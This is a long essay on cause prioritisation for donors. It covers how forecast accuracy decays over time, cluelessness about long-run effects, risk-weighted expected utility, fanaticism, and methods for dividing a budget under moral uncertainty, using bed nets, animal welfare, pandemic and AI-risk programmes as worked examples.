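Predictions about the far future should be less accurate than predictions about next year. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Bernard tried to measure how quickly accuracy declines. He used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. He predicted each trial's later results from its early results and from separate data on how early outcomes relate to later ones, then compared his predictions with what happened.

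The average squared error grew by only 0.0009 a year, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Bernard combined this with a prior centred on no effect, with a variance of 0.054, which he took from the trials' actual results. The weight a donor should give to a prediction t years ahead is then:

0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.0009 × t)

This gives a weight of about 38% at 100 years. Using Bernard's unrounded figures, it falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168.

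Even this slow decline would matter a lot to a longtermist. If a programme seems to do the same amount of good every year for 10,000 years, the weighted total is only about 320 years' worth. In the opening example, one pandemic in a hundred ended a 10,000-year future. Counting that future as 320 years cuts the added loss from 800 billion years of life to about 26 billion. Reducing the pandemic's probability by a tenth of a basis point then costs $174 per DALY instead of $12, so the health programme, at $100 per DALY, ranks first again.

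That result is fragile. The 95% interval for the yearly growth in error runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no growth, in which case all 10,000 years would count. When Bernard tried other growth rates and allowed the growth to speed up or slow down, the weight fell to 10% after anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years. If the prior widens as fast as the error grows, the weight doesn't fall at all.

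The trials are also an odd guide to extinction, because predicting what a cash grant will do to a family's income in 2500 is a different problem from predicting whether there will be any families then. Bernard accepts that work on existential risk aims to move the world into a lasting, safer state, which may be better described by a model like Tarsney's, where later events can cancel a donor's effect. He thinks his own model still applies, because the difference between surviving and not surviving is a stream of value over time. But twenty years of data provide little evidence about how well anyone can predict that stream.

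### Not knowing whether the effects are good

Shrinkage on a logarithmic scale assumes that every programme does some good, because a harmful programme has a negative value and negative numbers have no real logarithm. But some philosophers think that donors often can't tell whether a donation's total effects are good or bad, a problem known as cluelessness.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two versions of the problem of cluelessness. In the simple version, someone helps an old lady across the road and delays other pedestrians by a few seconds. The delay changes who meets whom, which children they conceive and what those children later do. These effects don't fade over time, and they are unlikely to actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the total will typically be about 80 times the size of one effect.

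Greaves argues that this shouldn't trouble anyone who goes by expected value. The delay might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking on, and there is no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities therefore cancel in expectation, leaving only the foreseeable effects. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that even the simple ones are more troubling than she allows.

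The complex version arises when someone has some reasons to think an action's long-run effects will tend to be good, other reasons to think they will tend to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Assuming the chances are equal would be arbitrary, because the two sets of reasons aren't symmetrical.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, builds on this to challenge the way effective altruists rank charities. The argument has five premises:

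1. A donor who cares only about doing the most good should count all the effects of a donation, however distant.
2. The indirect, long-run effects are probably much larger than the direct ones.
3. The evidence about those effects is too incomplete and conflicting to support one precise set of probabilities, so the donor should hold a range of them.
4. The donor should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on *every* set of probabilities in the range. This is the maximality rule.
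5. For many pairs of charities, some sets favour one and some favour the other.

The donor therefore has no reason to prefer either charity in such a pair. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish. He concludes that a donor concerned only with impartial good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

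Suppose $100 million of nets directly saves 1 million healthy years, and their long-run effects either add 5 million more or take away 5 million. If the evidence supports any probability from 30% to 70% that the long-run effects are good, the total expected value lies between a loss of 1 million years and a gain of 3 million. A charity that reliably produced 13,000 healthy years and had no long-run effects would be better on some of these probabilities and worse on others. Raising the direct benefit of nets by 10% wouldn't settle which is better, as it would if the two were tied.

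Estimates may also omit consequences that nobody has thought of. A donor in 1900 could not have put a probability on an AI takeover or a pandemic caused by a pathogen built from mail-order DNA. Today's donors presumably have similar gaps, and using wider probability ranges doesn't fill them. They could assume that the unimagined effects cancel out, but that is harder to defend when the effects they can imagine don't cancel out.

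### Does global health escape?

Choosing bed nets because their effects seem well understood doesn't avoid cluelessness, since nets are Greaves's main example of the problem. Trials of nets don't measure their effects on later population or on governments. It is unclear how much saving children enlarges later generations, and people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Foreign funding of health services could also weaken the pressure on governments to provide them.

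AI safety has a related problem, since a grant may make systems safer or bring dangerous ones sooner. Nets have a clear direct benefit and uncertain side effects, whereas the long-run effect is the purpose of an AI safety grant. This gives a longtermist some reason to favour AI work, because researchers at least study whether it lowers the risk. It also means that an AI safety grant has little to recommend it if its effect on the risk is unclear, while nets save children even though their side effects are uncertain.

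A donor can still rank bed nets first by ignoring long-run effects, but needs a reason to ignore them. Someone might feel a special duty to help identifiable people in need, or not regard future people's interests as their concern. Those reasons are respectable, but they are not available to the donor Mogensen starts with, who cares only about impartial good.

One reply to this argument is that donors should settle on a precise credence anyway. In the example above, nets have positive expected value if the chance of good long-run effects is above 40%. On this view, a donor whose best guess is 50% should fund them. Greaves allows that this may be right. But the reply is less convincing when the long-run effects are larger. If they are a hundred times larger, the threshold is 49.9%, and few people would claim to know the probability that precisely.

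Others object to the maximality rule because, with three or more options, it can allow one that isn't the best on any set of probabilities. A stricter rule would allow only options that are the best on at least one set. But the two rules agree when there are only two options, so the stricter rule wouldn't change the comparison between nets and Make-A-Wish.

A blunter objection is that the same reasoning would seem to permit funding a charity that *spread* malaria, since the long-run effects of that are unclear too. Many people take this to show that a premise is false, even if they can't say which. A defender can answer that duties not to harm people rule out such a charity whatever its long-run effects. That answer is fair, but it means that donors sometimes need moral reasons other than total consequences, and those may also give them a reason to fund bed nets rather than grant wishes.

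Many people respond to cluelessness by giving less or nothing. This may be a form of difference-making risk aversion, but it doesn't avoid the uncertainty, because spending the money on oneself also has unknown effects.

### The case for explicit models

Karnofsky concluded that a formula that omits most of what a donor knows can be less accurate than the donor's intuition. He preferred to present his judgement as a judgement. Amodei added that people are easily swayed by numbers because the caveats seem to disappear once the numbers are written down. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to reducing everything to one adjusted probability, since this treats a well-supported 50% estimate the same as a poorly supported one.

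Critics can fairly call an estimate of $18 per life-year falsely precise when equally defensible inputs give $0.125 or $1,600. Simulations and ranges help, but they cover only uncertainty about the inputs. As Bernard points out, they can't measure the chance that the whole model is wrong, which may be the larger source of uncertainty.

Donors who compare options by intuition rather than with a model are also subject to the optimiser's curse, because they still make errors and still pick the option that looks best. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) observes that informal thinking about where to give also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation. The curse is harder to correct for in intuitive judgements because nobody has recorded how large the errors might be.

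People are also poor at telling a hundredfold difference from a ten-thousandfold one by intuition. Jonah S., commenting on Karnofsky's post, argued that this matters most when comparing catastrophic risks with international aid, where the true differences may be that large. Amodei disagreed. He thought that the harder question in 2011 was whether anyone could usefully reduce risks such as engineered pandemics, and that a detailed model wouldn't help until someone could.

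Writing the numbers down lets other people find the mistakes, which is the best argument for doing it. A reader caught the wrong catastrophe probability in Hazem's estimate, a red team caught GiveWell's reliance on one source for malaria deaths, and a reader also prompted Smith and Winkler's correction. An intuition that AI safety is "probably better" than bed nets could contain an equally large error that nobody could identify.

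GiveWell has kept its best-guess models, but its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* proposes adding low and high values for the most important inputs, running simple simulations in some cases and spending more time on considerations outside the model. This seems sensible for bed nets, where the range of estimates is narrow enough to inform a decision. It seems less useful for AI risk, where the range may include both a severe waste of money and the best use of it anyone has found.

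In a follow-up to his 2011 post, Karnofsky suggested a compromise in which donors use estimates to check that a programme meets a minimum standard, then choose among those that do by the strength of the evidence. That would usually favour nets. It would also discard any programme whose value lies mostly in a small chance of being hundreds of times better. In the worked example, half of the expected value came from such a chance.

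## Attitudes to risk and very small probabilities

A donor who trusts an estimate completely may still not want to bet on a very small probability. Suppose the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive. The gamble saves 8,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as the certain option, but many people would still choose to save the 1,000.

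### Three kinds of caution

People who call themselves risk-averse can mean different things. Some most want to avoid the worst states of the world and will pay extra to insure against them, which tends to favour preventing catastrophes. Others most want to avoid wasting their own money. This second attitude, called difference-making risk aversion, tends to favour global health, because a large grant for bed nets will almost certainly save someone, while a grant to prevent extinction is very unlikely to change anything.

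Still others ignore outcomes with a probability below some cut-off. The cause this favours depends on where they set the cut-off and which probability they compare with it.

Clatterbuck also discusses ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. It usually favours global health too, but it reflects the donor's preference, whereas shrinkage corrects an estimate that is probably too high.

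### Weighting the odds

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, sets out a formula for risk aversion called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁ to uₙ. The donor is sure of getting at least u₁, and has some probability p₂ of getting at least u₂, and so on up to pₙ. Then:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

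The function r expresses the donor's attitude to risk. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements that the donor is unlikely to get count for less. In Buchak's example, a day at the beach is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Its expected value is 4, but squaring the probabilities of at least warm weather (80%) and of hot weather (40%) gives 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3, or 3.12.

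In the opening choice, the sure option scores 1,000 whatever r is. The gamble scores r(0.000001) × 8 billion, so the donor switches to the sure option if they weight the one-in-a-million chance at less than an eighth of its actual probability. If r(p) = p^k, this happens when k is above about 1.15.

| k | Sure number of lives worth as much as a 50% chance of saving 100 | Score of the one-in-a-million gamble |
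|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8,000 |
| 1.1 | 47 | 2,000 |
| 1.15 | 45 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 8 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.008 |

A donor needs very little risk aversion to reject the gamble. One who would accept saving 45 lives for certain in place of a 50% chance of saving 100 seems only slightly risk-averse, yet is already indifferent between the gamble and the alternative.

But this calculation counts only the lives the donor saves. Suppose instead that the donor cares about the state of the world, that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that the gamble lowers this chance by one in a million. With r(p) = p², the 95% chance of survival has a weight of 0.9025, and the gamble raises it by 0.0000019. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is worth 15,200 lives, while the health programme is still worth 1,000. The degree of risk aversion that made the gamble almost worthless in the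 first calculation nearly doubles its value here, from the 8,000 lives it would save in expectation.

The boost disappears if catastrophe is more likely than survival. With r(p) = p², a donor who puts the chance of catastrophe above 50% would value the gamble at less than 8,000 lives.

Buchak makes a related distinction between existential insurance, which makes a terrible outcome less likely, and an existential lottery ticket, which makes a wonderful one more likely. Pandemic precautions are insurance, and a programme to colonise Mars is a lottery ticket. She compares both with a steady health programme, assuming all three add the same expected value. A risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last, while a risk-seeking donor does the opposite.

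Neither of them puts the health programme first, and a donor would do so only if averse to ambiguity. In her example each programme adds 1 unit of expected value, but the insurance might add anything from 0 to 2. A donor who gives the pessimistic figure of 0 three-quarters of the weight scores the insurance at 0.5, half as much as the health programme.

### Duffy's twelve scenarios

Duffy's scenarios for Rethink Priorities come from a study that tested several kinds of risk aversion. The low, middle and high estimates used earlier are Scenarios 1, 4 and 7. She counted only the next few generations, so none of the results depend on a vast future.

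The scenarios combine different sizes of success with three sets of odds. "Speculative" projects have a 20% chance of having any effect, while "mixed" and "reliable" projects have a 90% chance. If a project has an effect, the chance that it is good is 55% for speculative and mixed projects and 90% for reliable ones. Duffy considers Scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they remove so much risk for the money.

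She compared these with bed nets and three animal programmes. Cage-free campaigns press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. One shrimp programme would stun shrimp before slaughter, and the other, which is hypothetical, would reduce the ammonia in their water. The value of the animal programmes depends on each species' welfare range, meaning how intense its experiences can be compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities' estimates average 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp if they are sentient. Duffy also tried much lower estimates, 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp.

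The table gives healthy years per $1,000, adjusted for each attitude to risk. The risk-adjusted figures are approximate because they are converted from Duffy's rounded logarithmic scores.

| Option | Basis points removed per $1 billion if it works | No risk aversion | Actual difference made (two models) | Change in the odds | Worst states | Worst states and ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
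| Speculative: 1 | 0.5–5 | 13 | −8, −8 | −13 | 3 | −2 |
| Speculative: 2 | 1–10 | 47 | −16, −13 | −25 | 5 | −3 |
| Speculative: 9 | 50–150 | 806 | −500, −500 | −400 | 130 | −60 |
| Speculative: 12 | 500–1,000 | 6,320 | −3,200, −3,200 | −3,200 | 1,000 | −400 |
| Mixed: 3 | 0.5–5 | 88 | −16, −6 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Mixed: 5 | 1–10 | 200 | −60, −40 | 40 | 25 | 6 |
| Mixed: 8 | 5–15 | 422 | −130, −100 | 160 | 60 | 25 |
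| Reliable: 4 | 0.5–5 | 188 | 2, 30 | 130 | 25 | 16 |
| Reliable: 6 | 1–10 | 374 | 0, 60 | 250 | 50 | 30 |
| Reliable: 7 | 5–15 | 844 | −16, 100 | 630 | 130 | 100 |
| Reliable: 10 | 50–150 | 8,525 | 400, 1,300 | 6,300 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Reliable: 11 | 500–1,000 | 67,125 | 10,000, 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Bed nets | – | 19 | 20, 16 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher welfare range | – | 1,132 | 800, 630 | 630 | 1,300 | 630 |
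| Cage-free campaigns, lower | – | 73 | 50, 50 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Less ammonia for shrimp, higher | – | 1,471 | 320, 400 | 60 | 500 | 80 |
| Less ammonia for shrimp, lower | – | 18.5 | 5, 6 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Stunning shrimp, higher | – | 38 | 13, 16 | 6 | 25 | 10 |
| Stunning shrimp, lower | – | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without risk aversion, existential risk work is about ten times as cost-effective as nets if it reduces that risk by an expected 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. In Scenario 7, the best plausible scenario, it is 44 times as cost-effective as nets.

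Aversion to making no actual difference changes the results most. Under these models, a project gets credit only if it actually prevents a catastrophe. Even a low level of aversion makes every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Scenario 7 scores −16 in one of the two models and 100 in the other. This is surprising because Scenario 10, which has the same probabilities and a larger effect, does well in both. Random variation in simulating such rare events may be the reason.

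Reliable projects do much better if lowering the *probability* of a catastrophe counts as making a difference, whether or not one would have happened. Scenario 4 then keeps about two-thirds of its value, which is roughly eight times the value of nets. The speculative projects still have negative scores at the higher level of aversion shown here, but every scenario has a positive score at the lower level Duffy tested.

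The "worst states" results are harder to interpret. Duffy writes that this attitude makes existential risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes, as Buchak's formula would suggest. But her scores show the reverse, since Scenario 4's tenfold lead over nets nearly disappears. I doubt a donor could rely on that column without understanding the discrepancy.

Even with the lower welfare ranges, cage-free campaigns are roughly two and a half to four times as cost-effective as bed nets under every attitude to risk in the table. Duffy assumed that health and animal programmes have little chance of doing harm, which favours them whenever she penalises the risk of backfiring.

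### Wanting to make the difference oneself

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that a donor's aversion to making no difference conflicts with benevolence, understood as wanting the world to be better.

In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. Each safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. If both men dislike the risk of achieving nothing, both will choose the safe project, and their combined benefit will be slightly less than four lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to save four lives between them.

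The loss can be much larger. Suppose each man values his own impact at the square root of the lives he saves. He would then prefer a safe project with a net benefit of only 1.1 lives, and together they would save 2.2 lives instead of four.

This attitude can also lead a single donor to choose the worse grant. Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A steady grant adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 on heads or 10 on tails. A riskier grant adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 30. Both grants give a 50% chance of 10, but the other 50% is a chance of 30 with the riskier grant and only 20 with the steady one. The riskier grant is clearly better for the world, yet the square-root donor would choose the steady one to avoid a 50% chance of having done nothing.

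Greaves and colleagues do not go so far as to call such preferences immoral. People may reasonably want their own lives to be meaningful, but that is a different aim from doing the most good. *Better difference-making views* adds that difference-making risk aversion tends to favour doing nothing, because almost any act could cause one distant disaster and prevent another, and this attitude gives more weight to the disaster caused than to the one prevented.

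Donors can avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake by considering what they achieve as a group. If 10,000 donors each take an independent one-in-1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Thinking as a group helps much less with extinction, because everyone is trying to prevent the same event. In Duffy's middle scenario, $1 billion has about a one-in-6,250 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even $10 billion would have only about a one-in-625 chance, ignoring diminishing returns, so a whole community that strongly wanted to make a difference might still choose nets.

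### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Aversion to the worst states favours preventing extinction only if extinction is among them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that a long future full of suffering would be worse than extinction, and that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one slightly more likely.

He compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works for a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity. The values and current chances in the table below are illustrative. The last two columns show how he assumes a donation to each charity would change those chances, in units of some tiny probability.

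| Future | Value | Current chance | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | 10% | +3 | −2 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10 | 79% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 0 | 10% | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 1% | +1 | −2 |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by 220 units, and one to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by 20. With the risk weighting r(p) = p², a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers risk-weighted value by 55 units, because the extra chance of misery subtracts 198 and the better futures add only 143. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by 289.

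Pettigrew thinks that morality requires some risk aversion, because a decision should reflect the attitudes of everyone it affects and give more weight to the cautious. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains neutral on the conclusion that longtermists should hasten extinction, and expects many readers to see it as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or consequentialism. His calculation leaves out any wrong done by ending people's lives against their will.

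The result depends on the Happy Future Fund making misery more likely. If a grant made extinction less likely and a good future more likely without making misery more likely, it would be worthwhile at any level of risk aversion. Pettigrew's argument is therefore most troubling for work that helps humanity survive without affecting what kind of future follows, which includes much of pandemic prevention. It is less troubling for AI safety work that also makes a permanent dictatorship less likely.

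### The dispute over fanaticism

Expected value can favour bets at far worse odds than one in a million. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either save one life from malaria for certain or fund research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible. Even if that chance were one in 10^100, the research would have the higher expected value. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any modest certain good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain good.

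He shares the intuition that this is absurd but doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a one in 100 chance of being wrong as when the chance is one in a million. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger consequences than accepting it.

His simplest argument starts with saving one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more seems better still. If each step cuts the probability by 1% of its current level, the probability falls below one in a million after 1,375 steps. If every step is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who denies this has to say that at some step, no number of lives saved is large enough to make up for a 1% cut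 in the probability.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) uses similar reasoning to show that every theory has at least one of three unpleasant features. Reckless theories imply that it can be better to stake great goods on tiny chances of enormous ones. Timid theories imply that it can be better to give up enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The result supports fanaticism only for people who find recklessness the least bad of the three.

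Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap total value, so that each extra life adds less as the total approaches the cap. But the value of saving lives then depends on how much good the world already contains, including in the distant past, so a donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism can end up refusing a gamble even when they know that learning about such remote events would lead them to accept it, whatever they learned.

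Bradley Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. Otherwise, he argues, people who maximise expected utility can ruin themselves on bets they will almost certainly lose. The worry is sensible, but with a cut-off, a funding decision can depend on how donors choose to divide a grant. In Duffy's middle scenario, a $10 million project has a one in 625,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the cut-off were one in a million, a funder would approve the project but reject each of its ten $1 million parts.

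Rethink Priorities doesn't think the arguments for any one decision theory are decisive. It plans to keep calculating expected value, which it thinks usually gives the same answer as expected value with tiny probabilities rounded down. It will also use risk-averse theories to look for options that do well under several approaches.

### Are AI and pandemic grants long shots?

A small donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny, but far larger than one in 10^100. Greaves and colleagues suggest that $1,000 might have a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. In Duffy's low scenario the chance is about one in 67 billion, some 15 trillion times higher. Many cut-offs would still exclude it, but a donor can accept those odds without accepting fanaticism.

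The catastrophe may be fairly likely. Most of the AI forecasts discussed earlier ranged from a fraction of a per cent to 25%. Greaves and colleagues point out that the tiny probability is the chance that one donor makes the difference. Suppose a donor ignores probabilities below one in 1,000. If the donor applies this rule to states of the world, a 3% risk of extinction from AI still counts, and so does a small reduction in it. If the donor applies it to the chance that the grant makes a difference, the rule excludes nearly all existential risk work.

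The same rule could treat AI and pandemics differently. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate implies a 0.014% chance of extinction per century, which a one-in-1,000 cut-off would exclude even when applied to states of the world. The rule could also exclude the largest estimates of future value. A donor who funds AI safety because of a one-in-a-million credence in a vast future is relying on a very small probability, even if an AI catastrophe is likely.

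Pandemic grants have another advantage for donors who want to make a difference, because they can do good without preventing extinction. If a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 occurs once in 105 years, a stockpile of masks that lasts a decade has about a 9% chance of being available during one. Clatterbuck tentatively rates protective equipment and air filtration as good choices under every kind of risk aversion, since they have predictable effects and are unlikely to backfire. She is more cautious about rapid vaccine platforms, which might also make it easier to engineer viruses, and most worried about searching for or creating dangerous viruses to prepare for them.

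She thinks AI governance work and tests of AI models look fairly safe. A pause could be riskier if it let reckless developers get ahead, and building new AI agents looks worse still to most risk-averse donors. These are guesses rather than results from her team's models, but they suggest that a cautious donor has good reason to choose carefully within AI and biosecurity before ruling out either cause.

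## Dividing a budget between worldviews

A donor who has settled on an attitude to risk may still be unsure whether future generations count. In many of the calculations so far, the answer determines whether bed nets or AI safety ranks first. The donor therefore needs an aggregation method, a rule that turns several worldviews and the donor's credence in each into one decision.

Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.5 in each of two worldviews and scores a dollar spent on each cause like this:

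| Worldview | Health | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-focused | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Longtermist | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

Pandemic prevention ranks second in both worldviews because it protects people alive today and also makes extinction a little less likely. For simplicity, we assume that each dollar spent on a cause does as much good as the one before.

### Five methods, one example

The simplest method is to follow the most credible worldview and ignore the rest. It gives no answer when the credences are equal. A donor whose confidence in the present-focused view falls from 51% to 49% would move the whole budget from health to AI. The result also depends on how finely the donor divides the worldviews. A donor with 40% credence in the present-focused view and 30% in each of two slightly different longtermist views would fund health, even though they think longtermism is more likely to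 be right.

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC) treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The donor averages each cause's scores, weighted by credence, and funds the cause with the highest average. Health and AI both average 0.5 and pandemics average 0.7, so pandemics get the whole budget. But a longtermist might object that far more is at stake on their view, so their scores should be much larger. If the donor multiplies the longtermist scores by a million, AI averages 500,000, pandemics about 350,000 and health still 0.5, so AI gets the whole budget. A multiplier of 2.4 is enough to put AI first. With a multiplier of a million, AI comes first for anyone whose credence in longtermism is above about one in 430,000.

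*Proportional splitting* divides the money among worldviews in proportion to the donor's credence in each. Each share goes to the cause that scores highest under that worldview, so here half goes to health and half to AI. This method doesn't require comparing scores across worldviews, but it is wasteful, because the split scores 0.5 under each worldview and spending everything on pandemic prevention would score 0.7 under each.

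*Nash bargaining* treats the worldviews as parties negotiating over the budget. It chooses the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. If each would get zero, spending everything on pandemic prevention gives a product of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and an even split between global health and AI risk reduction gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Pandemic prevention therefore gets the whole budget. Multiplying the longtermist scores by a million multiplies both products by a million, so the division stays the same.

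To allow for unequal credences, the donor can raise each worldview's gain to the power of the donor's credence in that worldview. Pandemic prevention still gets the whole budget when both credences are between 30% and 70%. With 80% credence in longtermism, a third of the money goes to AI and two-thirds to pandemics. If pandemic prevention scored 0.49 on both views instead of 0.7, a donor with equal credences would return to the even split between health and AI.

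The outcome also depends on the starting allocation. If all the money already goes to health and stays there when talks fail, any deal that helps the longtermist side leaves the present-focused side worse off, so the allocation stays the same.

A *moral parliament* is an imaginary assembly in which each worldview has seats in proportion to the donor's credence in it. Its delegates debate, trade favours and vote. The idea doesn't specify a voting rule, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Under approval voting, for example, delegates approve every option that scores close enough to their favourite. If the threshold is 70% of the favourite's score, every delegate approves pandemic prevention, but if it is 80%, global health and AI risk reduction tie.

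Under the Borda count, delegates give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, and all three causes tie. Adding cash transfers to the list breaks the tie, even though no delegate changes their ranking of the original causes. The present-focused delegates rank cash transfers just below health, and the longtermists rank them level with health at the bottom. With four options, a first choice gets three points and the two options tied at the bottom get half a point each. Health now wins with 3.5 points, against 3 each for pandemics and AI.

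| Method | Health | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible worldview, present-focused at 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Most credible worldview, longtermist at 51% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| MEC, scores as given | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MEC, longtermist scores multiplied by a million | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Proportional splitting | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Nash bargaining from zero | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Moral parliament, approval at 70% of the best score | 0% | 100% | 0% |

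### Comparing scores between moral theories

MEC is attractive because it takes account of how much is at stake. If a choice is trivial on one view and disastrous on another, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the possible disaster. But comparing the stakes requires a common scale, and neither worldview includes one. A present-focused donor can say that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, but not how the value of saving one life on their view compares with its value on a longtermist's.

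A donor can compare value across two worldviews by assuming that something matters equally on both, but the result depends on what they pick. Suppose extinction is as bad as 8.2 billion deaths on the present-focused view and 100 trillion on the longtermist view, and the donor has equal credence in both. If saving one life today has the same value on both views, preventing extinction is worth about 50 trillion lives on average. If preventing extinction has the same value on both views, saving a life is worth one 8.2-billionth as much on the present-focused view and one 100-trillionth as much on the longtermist view. Averaging those two values makes preventing extinction worth about 16.4 billion lives.

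The difference is large enough to affect the ranking. In Duffy's low scenario, $1 billion reduces extinction risk by 0.15 basis points, while the same amount spent on nets saves about 233,000 lives. With the same credences and facts, risk reduction is about 3,200 times as good as nets at the higher value, but only about 6% better at the lower one.

Open Philanthropy illustrated the same problem in 2018 by comparing the view that chickens matter at least 1% as much as people with the view that only humans matter. If a human life has the same value on both views, even a 10% credence that chickens matter that much would direct a great deal of money to helping them. If a chicken's life has the same value on both views instead, a 10% credence that only humans matter would favor spending on humans almost as strongly as certainty would.

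Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose putting theories on one scale and giving their scores equal variance, so that no theory dominates just because its numbers are large. Davis (2025) discusses this proposal in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*. In the worked example, this rescaling cancels the multiplier of a million, and pandemics come first again.

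But the variance depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a reckless race to build AI, which scores −10 on the longtermist view (before any multiplier) and 0 on the present-focused view. Nobody would fund it, but it increases the variance of the longtermist scores so much that, after rescaling, the gap between AI and health on that view is only a tenth as large as on the present-focused view. Under MEC, the whole budget then goes to health. Davis points out that analysts might drop extreme scores like this one, shrink them or give them extra weight, and that the theory doesn't determine which is right.

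Another problem comes from the philosopher Calvin Baker. For any moral theory, there is a second theory that gives the same advice but claims that far more is at stake. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and 0.1% credence in a version with stakes 100,000 times as high. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) multiplies credence by stakes, so the less credible version counts for 1,000 times as much as the ordinary one.

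Present-focused donors could use the same trick. Even if the longtermist scores were multiplied by a million, a 1% credence in a present-focused view with scores a billion times as high would move the whole budget back to global health. This is a moral version of fanaticism. Methods that use only rankings avoid it, but they count a mild preference as much as a strong one.

### Does the method matter more than the ethics?

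Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, argues that the choice of aggregation method may matter more than that of moral theory. He tested this with the organisation's moral parliament tool on nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. In one test he gave equal credence to all the moral theories in the tool. In others he left out Nietzscheanism, kept only consequentialist theories, or gave more popular theories unequal credences.

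With the same credences and facts about the projects, some methods gave at least 75% of the budget to health, others gave that much to animals, and others to catastrophic risk, with some shares close to 100%. Adding a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest-management practices, substantially changed the Borda result when only consequentialist theories were included. The other methods' results changed slightly.

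Davis also thinks there is too little evidence for anyone to be confident in one method. He says nobody studied moral uncertainty thoroughly until about 2000, and that MacAskill's longer work on it dates from 2014. Effective altruists are usually wary of a single randomised trial, and Davis considers a persuasive philosophical argument for MEC weaker evidence than that. Philosophers mostly test theories against imagined cases, and every theory gives some answers that seem wrong. He cites a table in which Nick Beckstead compared five views in population ethics on twelve cases, and every view had a problem with at least one case.

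To show how little confidence this justifies, he imagines ten rival theories of the origin of life that scientists have debated for decades without decisive evidence. An outsider shouldn't give any one of them much more than a 10% chance of being right, and certainly not more than 50%.

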